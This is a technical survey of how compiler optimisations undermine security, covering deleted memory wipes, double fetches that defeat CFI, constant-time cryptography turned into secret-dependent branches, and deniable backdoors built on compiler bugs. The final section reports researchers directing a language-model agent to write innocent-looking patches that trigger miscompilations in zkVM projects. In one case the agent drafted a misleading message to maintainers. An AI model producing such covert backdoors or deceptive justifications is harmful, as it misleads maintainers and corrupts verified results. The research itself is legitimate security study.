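Du, Alrawi and colleagues (2023) made a larger measurement in *Improving Security Tasks Using Compiler Provenance Information Recovered At the Binary-Level*. They compiled 36 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a testing programme for open-source software, and 33 programs found in a home router, using a version of LLVM 14 that logged each deleted instruction and the reason for deleting it. Across 4,555 binaries built at `-O3`, they found 53 lost wipes with security implications, in 10 projects. Of these, 37 left data on the stack and 16 left it on the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs.

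Linux-PAM, which checks passwords when people log in to Linux, had the most cases, with 18. One left behind a buffer used for hashing a password. wpa_supplicant, which connects Linux machines to wireless networks, had five, including one that should have cleared the network key. Linux-PAM's developers had independently fixed all but one of their cases during the study, and they patched the last after hearing from Du and colleagues.

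These figures show that the problem persisted in important software long after developers knew of it; a GCC bug report had described it in 2002. They don't give a failure rate, because the study did not count the wipes that survived. The problem also affects embedded devices. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025), a study of competitions in securing them, found that compilers had removed some of the teams' `memset` wipes.

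### One read in the source, two in the binary

A compiler can also weaken a program by adding a read. This can create a double fetch, in which the program reads a value from memory to check it, then reads it again to use it. If another thread (a part of the program running at the same time) changes the value between the two reads, the program uses a value it never checked.

Programmers sometimes write double fetches themselves. NCC Group (2022) describes a 2008 flaw in which the Windows kernel accessed user-controlled memory twice without checking whether its size had changed. This let people with an account on the machine gain extra privileges. A careful reviewer could find such a flaw in the source, but when the compiler creates the double fetch, the source contains only one read.

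C permits the extra read. If one thread writes to an ordinary variable while another is using it, and the program doesn't coordinate them, the behaviour is undefined. The compiler may therefore assume that a second read returns the same value as the first. Processors have few registers, so reading a value again can be more efficient than keeping it in one. The compiler may also "spill" the value, which means saving it on the stack and loading it back later.

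### WarpAttack

*WarpAttack* (Xu, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2023) uses these extra reads to attack control-flow integrity (CFI). Many attacks use a memory bug to overwrite an address the program will later jump to. CFI limits the damage by working out in advance where each such jump may legitimately go and checking the destination when the program runs. Its designers assume that an attacker can change any of the program's data but not its code.

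CFI usually leaves one kind of jump unchecked. Compilers often translate a `switch` statement, which picks one of several cases, into a jump table, a read-only list with an address for each case. The program checks that the case number is within the table, looks up the address and jumps to it. An attacker can't alter the table, and the number has passed a bounds check, so the jump looks safe. It is safe if the number stays in a register between the check and the lookup. But Xu and colleagues found machine code like this, slightly simplified:

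```
cmp  dword [r13 + 0x118], 6     ; read the number and check it
ja   default_case
mov  eax, dword [r13 + 0x118]   ; read the number again
...                             ; look up its address in the table
jmp  rax
```

If an attacker changes the number between the two reads, the program reads past the end of the table and may take its jump destination from memory that the attacker controls. CFI doesn't check this jump.

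The attack is hard to time because the attacker must change the number after the bounds check reads it but before the jump does. In tests of 2,000 runs, the attack never succeeded on a single processor core, and its highest success rate was 0.45%, on eight cores with seven attacking threads. Xu and colleagues nevertheless demonstrated a working attack on Firefox, although failed attempts can crash the browser and draw attention.

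An attacker also needs a good deal of access beforehand:

- a memory bug that allows writing to any address in the program
- control of a thread in the same program, which a malicious web page can get by starting background scripts
- a jump with a double fetch that the attacker can trigger.

The first requirement means that the source already has a serious bug. As with sanitizers, this hardly excuses the compiler's behaviour, because CFI exists to contain such bugs. WarpAttack is a way to turn an existing memory bug into full control of a program whose defences should have prevented it.

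### Affected compilers and programs

Xu and colleagues wrote a tool that searches binaries for these double fetches and ran it on six programs, using the official builds for up to five operating systems. Each double fetch it reports is a place where an attack might be possible, not a demonstrated attack. In a sample they checked by hand, about 3% of the reports were false alarms. The number of double fetches varied widely between builds of the same program. Chrome had 1,024 on Fedora Linux but only 16 to 24 on each of the other systems. Firefox had 659 on Debian, 31 on Ubuntu and none on Windows, while Java's runtime had almost none on any system.

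The compiler probably explains part of the variation. In small test programs, GCC 12.1 produced double fetches at `-O1` and above, whereas Clang 14 and Microsoft's compiler produced them only with optimisation off. Turning optimisation off can therefore create this flaw. Firefox's developers helped to identify settings under which Clang produced double fetches in optimised code, so raising the optimisation level does not reliably prevent them. The same pattern appeared in code for ARM, RISC-V and MIPS processors.

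Four of the six CFI systems that Xu and colleagues examined were vulnerable, including those built into GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler. A fifth, RAP, was not vulnerable because it turns off jump tables. Its developers had turned them off to protect against Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit how processors work internally. The sixth, Intel's hardware-based CET, could check these jumps, but only by marking every case in every table as a permitted destination, which would give attackers more places to jump to.

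Sometimes the bounds check disappears. Xu and colleagues found 120 jumps in Firefox that read their destination from a table without any check. In one example, also a multi-step failure, the compiler copied a function into its caller, determined that the case number would always be 1, and deleted the check as unnecessary. The program still stored the number in memory and read it back before the jump, which gives an attacker longer to change it.

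All but two of the 120 were in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory bugs. Leaving out the check is reasonable if the whole program is in safe Rust. But Firefox also contains C++, and an attacker could use a memory bug in the C++ code to change a value that the Rust code relies on.

### Proposed fixes for double fetches

The most direct fix is to stop the compiler from producing jump tables, and GCC has an option to do this. The Linux kernel is already built this way to protect against Spectre, so WarpAttack doesn't work on it, even though its CFI doesn't cover jump tables. Another fix is to check every computed jump, including those for `switch` statements. This would also guard against missing bounds checks but slow programs down.

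Xu and colleagues also want compilers to offer an option specifically for preventing double fetches. For the longer term, they suggest that programmers or security tools label sensitive code so that the compiler can optimise it differently. Microsoft's compiler already does something similar in one case. When its CFI is turned on, it keeps a `switch` statement's bounds check that it would otherwise delete. Mozilla and Microsoft acknowledged the findings, and Chromium's developers rated the problem as medium severity.

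## Constant-time cryptography turned back into secret-dependent branches

Refinement doesn't cover running time either, and in cryptography running time can reveal a key. If a program takes one path when a bit of the key is 1 and another when it is 0, one path may take longer. The two may also leave different traces in parts of the processor that programs share, such as the cache, a small store of recently used data. Trail of Bits' *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, the security company's August 2025 proposal to LLVM's developers, considers two kinds of attacker. A remote attacker times a server's responses over the network and repeats the measurement until the random delays average out. A local attacker can also run a program on the same machine and measure much more precisely.

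To prevent these attacks, cryptographers write constant-time code, whose branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets. Its running time may still vary, as long as the variation does not depend on the secret. On some processors, division is slower for some numbers than for others, so careful programmers avoid dividing secret values too.

### Choosing a value without a branch

Suppose a program has to set `result` to `a` if a secret bit `cond` is 1, and to `b` if it is 0. An `if` statement would create a branch that depends on the secret. Cryptographers usually write this instead:

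```c
mask = -cond;
result = (mask & a) | (~mask & b);
```

Computers store −1 as a row of ones, so if `cond` is 1, every bit of `mask` is 1. Then `mask & a` is `a`, `~mask & b` is zero, and combining them gives `a`. If `cond` is 0, every bit of `mask` is 0 and the result is `b`. The processor carries out the same operations in both cases.

If code looks up a secret position in a table by reading only that entry, it leaves a trace of the entry's address in the cache. Constant-time code instead reads every entry and uses a mask to discard all but the one it needs.

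This method is weak because the two lines above compute the same result as `cond ? a : b`, which is C's shorthand for "`a` if `cond`, otherwise `b`". A compiler that recognises the pattern may produce the result in whatever way it estimates to be fastest, and refinement still holds if it chooses a branch.

### How Clang breaks a table lookup in BearSSL

In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) traced this change one compiler pass at a time in BearSSL, a small library for encrypted internet connections. They used Clang 18 at `-O3` on a 64-bit x86 processor.

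Decrypting a message with RSA, a common encryption method, involves raising a number to a secret power. BearSSL takes the bits of that power a few at a time and uses each group as an index into a table of values computed in advance. The lookup, simplified and with its variables renamed, is this:

```c
for (i = 1; i < entries; i++) {
    mask = -equal(i, secret);
    for (w = 1; w < words; w++)
        out[w] |= mask & table[i][w];
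}
```

The outer loop visits each table entry. The branch-free function `equal` returns 1 if the entry's number, `i`, matches the secret index, `secret`, and 0 otherwise. The inner loop goes through the entry's words, copying them into `out` if the mask is all ones and leaving `out` unchanged if the mask is all zeros.

The first pass involved is InstCombine, the one that tidies up small groups of instructions. It reduces `equal` to a single comparison, which the compiler then inlines into the outer loop. On a later run, InstCombine recognises the mask arithmetic and replaces it with a `select`, the IR instruction that picks one of two values:

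```
%same   = icmp eq i32 %secret, %i
%picked = select i1 %same, i32 %word, i32 0
%new    = or i32 %old, %picked
```

The code is still constant-time at this point. The processor has a conditional move instruction, `cmov`, which copies a value only if a condition holds, without a jump. The back end could use it for the `select`.

The next pass to matter is loop unswitching. It looks for a condition that stays the same throughout a loop, tests it once before the loop starts, and makes a separate copy of the loop for each outcome. LLVM does this for a `select` as well as for an ordinary branch. Here `%same` doesn't change during the inner loop, so the pass turns it into a branch in the outer loop. One copy of the inner loop adds the entry's words to `out`. The other only ever adds zeros, so later passes delete it. Written back in C, the result would look like this:

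```c
for (i = 1; i < entries; i++) {
    if (i == secret)
        for (w = 1; w < words; w++)
            out[w] |= table[i][w];
}
```

The program now reads only the entry it needs, at a time that depends on the secret. Geimer and Maurice warn that an attacker could learn the index this way, which might allow attacks like earlier ones that recovered keys from cache timing.

Turning off loop unswitching keeps the `select`, but it doesn't make the binary safe. A later pass vectorises the inner loop, rewriting it to process four words at once and leaving any remaining words to an ordinary loop. The processor has no conditional move for groups of four, so the back end uses a branch, even though the `pblend` instruction could do a similar job.

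If vectorisation is off as well, the back end does turn the `select` into a `cmov`, but it then converts the `cmov` into a jump because jumping over the copy might save a read from memory. The lookup compiled to constant-time code only when Geimer and Maurice turned off loop unswitching, vectorisation and the conversion of conditional moves into jumps.

InstCombine's rewrite does no harm on this processor by itself, but it replaces the mask arithmetic with the `select` that later passes turn into a branch. The failure is awkward to fix, because removing the pass that created the branch lets another pass create one.

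BearSSL contains a very similar lookup for ECDSA, a method of signing messages, and loop unswitching breaks it in the same way. With unswitching off, the compiler unrolls the inner loop, writing out its iterations one after another. A different kind of vectorisation then applies, and the back end turns the `select` instructions back into AND operations, which happens to restore the original mask arithmetic and make the code constant-time again. When Geimer and Maurice also turned off unrolling, the leak returned.

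Compilers unroll loops to make them faster, and unrolling protects the key here only by accident. A tool that chose optimisation passes for speed alone, whether or not it used a trained model, could introduce or remove this leak without anyone noticing.

### Kyber and Curve25519

A simpler case comes from the reference implementation of Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. One function, `poly_frommsg`, turns a secret 32-byte message into 256 numbers, one for each bit. Each number is 1665 if the bit is 1, and 0 if it isn't:

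```c
mask = -(int16_t)((msg[i] >> j) & 1);
r[8*i+j] = mask & 1665;
```

Clang compiles this into a test of the bit, followed by a jump that skips loading 1665 if the bit is 0, so the program branches once for every bit of the secret. Antoon Purnal reported the leak in 2024 on a post-quantum cryptography mailing list run by NIST, the US standards agency. Geimer and Maurice traced it to the conversion of conditional moves, and found that Clang 18 introduced the leak but Clang 12 did not. In its 2025 proposal, Trail of Bits showed that the development version of Clang still produced the jump at `-O1`.

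In 2016 Kaufmann and colleagues published an attack on curve25519-donna, an implementation of a widely used method for agreeing on keys, when built with Microsoft's 2015 compiler. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Breaking Bad* that the timing variation came from the Windows runtime library, the supporting code that a compiled program calls for basic operations. A developer who checked only the machine code of curve25519-donna could have missed it.

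### Results across compilers and processors

Measuring how often compilers cause such leaks is hard because some cryptographic code already leaks before it is compiled. To isolate the compiler's effect, Geimer and Maurice compiled the same source with an older and a newer version of each compiler (Clang 12 and 18, GCC 9 and 13). A leak that appears only with the newer version must come from the compiler. They tested code from the BearSSL and Mbed TLS libraries, along with small examples that compilers were known to break. They ran each binary with 16 random secrets under Microwalk, a tool that records what the processor does and reports any instruction where the runs differ. They counted affected lines of source code rather than instructions, because inlining and unrolling can copy one leak many times.

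BearSSL's RSA and ECDSA code and the Kyber function did not leak when compiled with Clang 12, but Clang 18 added a small number of leaks in total.

GCC did better, even though its IR normally represents a conditional move as a branch. Geimer and Maurice attribute this partly to GCC simplifying mask arithmetic less aggressively, so the usual idiom tends to survive, and partly to a pass that converts branches into branch-free code where it can. All the leaks GCC added came from source code using `cond ? a : b`. In one small example, GCC merged two such expressions with overlapping conditions and could then no longer convert them into conditional moves. A programmer using GCC is therefore safer with masks than with `cond ? a : b`, at least on the processor Geimer and Maurice tested.

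In a much broader study, Schneider and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries with nine versions of GCC and 14 of LLVM, at up to seven optimisation settings, for six types of processor. This gave 6,608 planned binaries and 44,604 experiments, each testing one algorithm in one binary. About 85% of the experiments ran to completion.

Their tool emulates the processor, so it can test a binary built for any of the six. It runs each algorithm eight times with different keys and holds all other randomness fixed, so any difference in the branches taken or the addresses used must come from the key. To exclude leaks already present in the source, the team listed the functions known to have them and checked by hand that the remaining code followed constant-time guidelines.

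Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled, 429 (7.5%) had at least one branch that depended on the key, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one memory access that did. The affected libraries were BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, HACL\* and Libsodium, though Libsodium had only two reported leaks. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* describes the study as covering 19 libraries and five compilers. This appears to be a mistake, since Trail of Bits' slides about the same work, *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025), give the number of libraries as eight, as the paper does.

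The 7.5% is not the chance that a given program in everyday use leaks its key, because the experiments included many old compilers and unusual combinations of settings, and Schneider and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit each leak. But eight runs per experiment could easily miss a leak that appears only for rare keys. The study is most useful for showing where leaks are more common, which is on less popular processors, such as MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86, and with newer compilers. The number of leaks rose sharply at LLVM 12, which began to simplify mask arithmetic more aggressively.

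Even HACL\* was affected, although its developers had formally verified that its source code had no such leaks. The proof did not cover changes made by the compiler. One HACL\* function uses a mask to choose between two four-word numbers. LLVM versions 13 to 15 compiled it into a series of branches on RISC-V and 32-bit x86, at every optimisation level except `-O0`. On two other processors, LLVM produced code that calculates the address of the chosen number and reads only from there, which leaks the choice through the address it reads.

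BearSSL's exponentiation code had a similar problem with LLVM 15 at `-Os`, the setting for smaller binaries. The compiler used a `cmov` to choose an address, and the program then read from that address. So a reviewer who finds conditional moves and no branches in the machine code can't conclude that the code is constant-time.

Some of the branches don't save time. Botan's code for AES-GCM, a common encryption mode, combines a number with a carry using XOR. On RISC-V, LLVM 15 added a branch to skip the XOR when the carry was zero, although Schneider and colleagues point out that doing the XOR would be faster. For another part of Botan, GCC added a similar branch on MIPS and 32-bit x86 at every optimisation level, including `-O0`, so, as with double fetches, turning off optimisation is not a dependable defence.

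Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, tested a wider range of compilers, but only on x86. Their checker, DOCC, has three stages. The first runs the program many times and looks for statistical differences in timing. If it finds none, the second records the program's execution and tracks where secret data goes. The third uses symbolic execution, which works through every path with the inputs left as unknowns. This can prove that a small program has no leak, but larger programs have too many paths for it to finish.

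DOCC found leaks in 93 of 127 algorithms and in 1,845 of 12,917 test cases. Those totals overstate the compilers' role, because they include algorithms whose source already used secret-dependent table lookups. Among small building blocks, about a third of the samples that looked constant-time in C became leaky binaries, while 56% of those that leaked in C became constant-time binaries. Of 28 implementations from a NIST competition for lightweight encryption, 16 leaked with every compiler, and 11 leaked only with some combinations of compiler and settings.

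Gerlach and colleagues also found evidence that BearSSL's constant-time claims were sound. They tested parts of the library such as its AES and ChaCha20 ciphers, while the other two studies found leaks in its RSA and elliptic-curve code, so the results do not really conflict. Gerlach and colleagues also tried to identify which Clang settings caused leaks by switching settings on and off in combinations of up to three. They found no single setting responsible, as one would expect if several passes can each complete the same leak.

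### Turning off the passes responsible

Geimer and Maurice propose turning off only the passes they found to cause leaks. For Clang, these are loop unswitching, vectorisation and the conversion of conditional moves. For GCC, they are loop unswitching, jump threading and path splitting, the last two of which rearrange branches. Ordinary flags can turn off all three GCC passes, but Clang's settings for unswitching and conditional moves are undocumented.

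With these passes off, Microwalk found no leaks in any of the programs whose source was constant-time. Vectorisation mattered only for BearSSL's RSA code. The average loss of speed was small:

| Compiler | Passes turned off | BearSSL | Mbed TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang 18 | Loop unswitching, conditional-move conversion | 0.80% | 0.77% |
| Clang 18 | The same, plus vectorisation | 3.30% | 0.71% |
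| GCC 13 | Loop unswitching, jump threading, path splitting | 0.43% | 1.14% |

Geimer and Maurice call the effect on performance negligible because the variation between operations was much larger than these averages. For BearSSL with vectorisation off, the standard deviation was 8.22 percentage points, so some operations may have slowed down noticeably even though the average did not.

This is a good option for someone who has to ship a cryptographic library now, because it needs no changes to the source or the compiler. Trail of Bits considers it generally impractical because cryptographic operations usually run among other code that benefits from optimisation. The measurements suggest this objection is weak for a library compiled separately, but it is stronger when secrets pass through a large application.

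A more serious limitation is that the list of passes came from a small set of programs, two compiler versions and one type of processor. Geimer and Maurice acknowledge that other passes might cause leaks. A future compiler release could also add a new pass that leaks, which the flags would not disable.

### Hiding the choice from the optimiser

Cryptographers more often try to keep the compiler from recognising what their code does, for example by making the arithmetic more complicated than it needs to be. This works until a new version of the compiler can simplify the extra steps, and it can fail sooner. Schneider and colleagues found that every compiler they tried preserved the mask arithmetic in a popular implementation of Poly1305, a method for detecting tampering with messages. But when they made harmless-looking edits to similar constant-time code, such as moving the selection into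 its own function, compilers introduced leaks again. The researchers found no way to tell from the source alone whether a pattern was safe.

Another approach uses an empty assembly block, like the one that protects memory wipes in the Linux kernel. *Memory Safe Inline Assembly*, part of the documentation for Fil-C, a memory-safe version of C, gives the form `asm("" : "+r"(x))`, which makes the compiler assume that `x` may have changed. If a programmer applies it to a mask, the compiler can no longer assume that the mask is all ones or all zeros, so it has no basis for treating the arithmetic as a choice between two values.

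Programmers can also write the conditional move in assembly. In the discussion of Trail of Bits' proposal, one of the leaders of RustCrypto, a collection of cryptographic libraries in Rust, said the project had done this to stop LLVM from converting conditional moves into branches. It uses `cmov` on x86 and the equivalent instruction on ARM. On other processors, it uses a portable version with no guarantee, and these may include the processors on which Schneider and colleagues found leaks to be more common.

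Even assembly is a reliable defence only if the compiler leaves it unchanged. GCC and Clang currently do, but Geimer and Maurice cite a report that Sun's compiler treated assembly inside C code as a template and optimised it.

JavaScript programmers can't use inline assembly. Their code also reaches the user as source, and the JavaScript engine compiles and optimises it while it runs, so developers have no finished binary to inspect. *V8 Runtime Side-Channel Vulnerability in constant-time-js* (Miss Moth, 2026) describes how optimisations in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, introduced timing leaks into a library of constant-time functions. A 2020 guide accompanying the library had warned that such optimisations could not be ruled out.

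### A built-in function for constant-time selection

It would be more reliable if programmers could tell the compiler which choices must not become branches. Laurent Simon and colleagues built a function for this into a version of Clang by 2018, but never submitted it to LLVM. When cryptographers raised the idea with LLVM's developers in 2019, many liked it, but according to Geimer and Maurice the preferred answer was inline assembly. A similar request to GCC's developers also failed. Geimer and Maurice attribute this to compiler developers being rewarded mainly for making programs faster.

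Trail of Bits' 2025 proposal revives the idea as `__builtin_ct_select(cond, a, b)`. Clang would translate it into a special IR instruction, `llvm.ct.select`, which the optimisation passes would not be allowed to simplify. The back end would produce a conditional move if the processor has a suitable one, and mask arithmetic otherwise. Trail of Bits reports that in early tests by the Zurich group behind *Breaking Bad*, the function kept code constant-time at every optimisation level tested, with minimal slowdown for most operations.

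The function deals only with branches. It does not make division constant-time or stop a programmer from later using the chosen value as a memory address. Eli Friedman, an LLVM developer, objected that LLVM would still not define what the compiler may do with a secret value after the selection. He suggested a new type for secret values that permits only certain operations, and doubted that cryptographers would be satisfied with a feature that solved 99% of their problems. Another participant replied that they would be thrilled, because they currently have all of those problems.

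The maintainer of PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, also wanted a way to mark variables as secret. The compiler could then preserve code that is already correct and reject code that branches on a secret variable by mistake. Trail of Bits agreed that this would be useful but left it out because it would require changing the C language.

The contributors also disagreed about what should happen on a processor that the new function doesn't specifically support. Trail of Bits first planned to make compilation fail with an error. It later switched to generating mask arithmetic automatically, while admitting that some back ends, such as RISC-V's, might still turn certain patterns into branches. Failing with an error is less convenient, but it would never give programmers who asked for a constant-time binary a leaky one.

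Another way to make mistakes safer, suggested in the February 2026 code review, is to mark every value that is not secret instead of marking the secret ones. LLVM's passes may discard notes attached to IR instructions, so a note marking a value as secret could disappear. If a pass lost a note marking a value as not secret, the program would only run more slowly. Akshay K, a contributor from Trail of Bits, called this an interesting idea (*Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, 2026).

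The Clang patch that adds the function was still open on 22 May 2026, when an automated run failed only the test for the new function (LLVM, *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, 2026). Some accounts give the impression that the function is already available. Willison (2025), for example, quoted an announcement that Trail of Bits had developed the support "for LLVM 21", but the company's own post now describes the changes as under review. Friedman (2025) reviewed the Clang part that November in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, asked for documentation and a release note, and remained "generally skeptical of this approach". The following February, Akshay K (2026) explained in *Add documentation for llvm.ct.select constant-time intrinsics* that the work had stalled because it still lacked changes reviewers had requested.

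It has probably not been accepted since. LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1.0 don't list the function among the new built-in functions, and LLVM's list of changes to the IR for that release doesn't include `llvm.ct.select`. The function is also missing from the additions in the *Clang (In-Progress) Release Notes* for version 24, as they stood in December 2026. Release notes can be incomplete, but Friedman had asked for an entry.

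### Avoiding the ordinary compiler

Researchers have also built a version of CompCert proven to keep constant-time code constant-time. Schneider and colleagues say that developers rarely use such compilers because they support fewer processors and produce slower programs than GCC or LLVM.

Writing everything in assembly avoids the problem too, but it has taken too much expert work to do for every processor. Language models may be changing that. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library announced in November, consists entirely of code written by language models. It provides every algorithm used by a popular Python cryptography library, in assembly for six types of processor. Each implementation has a proof, checked by Lean, that the assembly is correct and constant-time. No optimiser runs on the assembly after that, so the passes described above can't undo its constant-time behaviour.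 The proofs rely on a model of how each processor's instructions behave, and a mistake in that model could hide a leak.

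## Source code written on purpose to trigger a compiler bug

None of the programmers in the cases so far wanted the compiler to weaken their code, but an attacker might. An attacker who knows of a bug that makes a compiler miscompile a certain pattern of code can deliberately write that pattern into a program. This crafted source follows the rules of the language, but the compiled binary contains the flaw the attacker wanted.

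### A backdoor in sudo

Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr demonstrated this in *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs* (2015) on sudo, a Unix program that lets selected users run commands as another user, usually root, which has full control of the machine. They chose a bug in Clang 3.3 that was already public. The original report, LLVM's *Wrong constant folding* (May 2013), contains a short program that checks whether `5 % (3 * x) + 2` equals 4, where `x` is a variable holding 1. The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division, so the answer is 2 + 2, and the check should pass. With optimisation on, it failed, although Clang got the answer right when `x` was replaced with the number 1. Clang 3.3 was released with the bug a month after the report.

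To decide who may become root, sudo goes through a list of rules and skips those that don't apply to the current user. Bauer and colleagues changed the code that skips rules, supposedly to print better debugging messages. They added a second condition for skipping a rule, which contains the arithmetic from the bug report, and a comment with an invented explanation. Under the rules of C the condition is always true, so the new source behaves like the old. Clang 3.3 miscompiled the condition, so sudo no longer skipped the rules it should have, and a user who appeared nowhere in the list could become root. When the same source was compiled with GCC or a later version of Clang, sudo refused that user.

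Reading the source more carefully would not have revealed the backdoor, because the source is correct. Bauer and colleagues used a formal verification tool to prove that the original and modified code were equivalent. That proof is sound, but it covers only the C program, and the compiler then translated that program incorrectly. The patched sudo also compiled without warnings and passed all its tests. Someone who doesn't have the affected compiler can't discover the backdoor, even in theory.

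This makes the sudo case different from the deleted safety checks, which one could blame on undefined behaviour in the source. It also differs from Ken Thompson's "trusting trust" attack, which *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes. In Thompson's attack the compiler is malicious, whereas Clang's developers made an honest mistake.

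The backdoor's code is needlessly complicated, and the people who wrote it hoped that a reviewer would reject it, although they thought that a patient attacker who sent such patches to many projects would sometimes succeed. The backdoor also lets in every user, so anyone who tried sudo from an unlisted account on an affected machine would notice. But an attacker who gets such a patch accepted can plausibly deny any bad intent, and the backdoor disappears on its own once people stop using the affected compiler.

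Bauer and colleagues thought that compiler bugs do not often make software insecure by accident, because most code is not miscompiled and most code is not critical to security.

### How often ordinary programs trigger these bugs

Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, measured how often miscompilation bugs affect ordinary software. They studied the effects of 45 such bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed on 309 Debian packages totalling more than 10 million lines of C and C++. Fuzzers, which test a compiler on many randomly generated or altered programs, had found 27 of the bugs. Users had run into 10 while compiling real software, and Alive, a tool that checks optimisations mathematically, had found the other 8.

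For each bug, the team compiled the packages with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix. If a package's two binaries differed, they ran its own tests on both.

| Who or what found the bugs | Bugs studied | Bugs that changed at least one package's binary | Test failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 27 | 12 | 1 |
| Users | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Alive | 8 | 2 | 0 |

For the fuzzer-found bugs, only 6% of package builds produced different binaries, and the differences affected about 0.2% of functions. The single test failure was in the command shell zsh. The compiler had moved a statement out of a loop, so the statement ran too early and zsh rejected valid input.

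The changed binaries were usually still correct. One loop-unrolling bug altered 202 packages, but it causes harm only if a loop runs more times than its counter can hold, and none of the loops the team inspected could do that.

The sample also included the bug behind the sudo backdoor, which could give any user root access. The compiler reached the code that its developers later fixed while compiling 158 of 307 ordinary packages, and the bug might have been triggered in at most 19 of them. It did not change any of the resulting binaries.

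Tests can miss a miscompilation. In the 39 packages where Marcozzi and colleagues could measure coverage, the tests ran a median of 47% of the program's statements. But when they repeated the experiment on SQLite, a database whose tests cover more than 98% of its statements, they found only one failure, which came from a miscompiled part of the test code. This is fairly strong evidence that bugs in a mature compiler rarely affect ordinary programs. They suggest that developers have already fixed the bugs that affect common patterns of code, leaving only unusual cases. They did not try to measure effects on security.

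Accidental compiler bugs that are rarely triggered can still be expensive. In July 2023 attackers exploited several trading pools on Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, through a bug in the compiler for Vyper, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Vyper lets programmers put a shared lock on several functions, so that nobody can call one of them while another is still running. Three versions of the compiler gave each function a separate lock, which allowed such calls. According to the post-mortem by Vyper's developers, they fixed the bug in 2021 without realising what it meant for programs already in use, and did not warn the projects affected. Programs compiled with those versions stayed vulnerable long after the fix. Nobody had planted the bug, and it was in how the compiler assigned storage, not in an optimisation pass.

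### Proofs of the wrong program

*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) studied both accidental and deliberate triggers in programs compiled for zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), where a miscompilation is particularly damaging. A zkVM runs a program and produces a short proof that it ran correctly, which other people can check without running the program. The proof covers the compiled binary, not the source, so if the compiler mistranslates the program, the zkVM proves the wrong result and everyone who checks the proof accepts it.

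Blockchain projects use zkVMs heavily. Tan and colleagues focused on SP1, which secures more than $17 billion in that industry, and also tested a second system, Jolt. Developers usually write zkVM programs in Rust and compile them through LLVM. They can't realistically turn optimisation off, because a proof takes more computation when the program executes more instructions.

The researchers first collected 88 known miscompilation bugs. They took 28 from the Rust compiler's issue tracker and the other 60 from a list of 124 bugs that LLVM's developers had fixed between July 2024 and September 2026. Most LLVM reports demonstrate the bug in IR, so the team had a language-model agent look for Rust programs that would trigger it, and kept the 60 bugs for which it succeeded. For each bug, they built two compilers that were identical except that only one included the fix, so any difference between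 the resulting programs must come from the bug.

When Tan and colleagues ran the 88 test programs, 48 gave a wrong output on SP1 and 46 on Jolt. Many of the others needed features that the zkVMs' simple processors lack, such as vector instructions. The researchers did not generate proofs for these runs because proving takes too much computation. The missing proofs matter little, since a zkVM proves whatever its executor has run, and the proofs generated in early experiments always matched the executor's output.

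They then looked for accidental damage in 13 existing programs from 10 popular SP1 projects, using the 48 bugs that worked on SP1. Of the 624 possible pairs of a program and a bug, 552 could be compiled:

- In 447 pairs, the two compilers produced identical binaries, so no input could reveal the bug.
- In 9 pairs, the binaries differed only in where code and data were placed.
- In 96 pairs, the code differed, but both versions gave the same output on every input tried.

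The evidence for the last group is weaker, because the team tried only between 1 and 83 inputs per program. They found a likely innocent explanation for many of the differences. Developers often fix a bug by switching off an optimisation for a whole class of code, even though only a small part of it was at risk. Marcozzi and colleagues had seen the same thing in Debian.

### Patches written by a language model

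Tan and colleagues had a language-model agent look for patches to each of 20 SP1 projects that would expose a known LLVM bug. Each patch had to look like an ordinary tidy-up or optimisation and leave the behaviour of the source unchanged. The agent was not allowed to paste in the example from the bug report, add undefined behaviour or weaken a check. A patch counted as a success only if two compilers produced programs from it that behaved differently on the same input, and the correctly compiled program still matched the original.

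The agent tried 366 project-bug pairs and succeeded on 12, across 11 of the 20 projects. The median cost was about $40 per project at list prices. Successful attempts took a median of 25 minutes.

In four of the 12 cases, the program finished normally but gave a wrong output. In one, an Ethereum client rejected a valid block. In another, a bridge, which passes information between blockchains, replaced 8 bytes of a record about validators with zeros. In the other two, the patches affected a program that edits signed photographs and proves which edits it made.

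In the remaining eight cases, the program failed on a valid input and produced no output. An attacker can't use this to prove something false, but a blockchain service that can no longer prove valid inputs stops making progress.

One of the photo patches adds a faster way to make slight brightness changes and sends all other changes to the existing image library. To decide where to send a request to darken by 128, the patch negates the number and compares the result with the original. An 8-bit signed integer runs from −128 to 127, so it can't hold +128, and Rust's wrapping negation turns −128 back into −128. The two numbers are equal, so the request should go to the library.

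While simplifying this code, LLVM's InstCombine pass kept an `nsw` ("no signed wrap") flag on a calculation that could now wrap. As a result, the compiled comparison evaluated to false. The fast code then ran with a brightness change of zero. The program published the original photo as the darkened one, and SP1 would have produced a proof that the edit took place.

The agent also drafted a message to the project's maintainers reporting correctness checks on all 36,608 combinations of pixel value and brightness change that the fast code was meant to handle. Those checks could all pass and still miss the flaw, because the fast code was not meant to handle −128.

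Tan and colleagues judged the patches' plausibility themselves. They rejected one further patch that the agent had reported as a success, because it visibly copied the structure of the bug report's example and had no good reason to exist. The accepted patches could also raise suspicion. The photo patch tests a range in a roundabout way when two comparisons would do, and the Ethereum patch compares three bytes using Rust's `unsafe` feature, which switches off some of the language's protections. A strict maintainer might refuse both for their style, but would have no reason to suspect the compiler.

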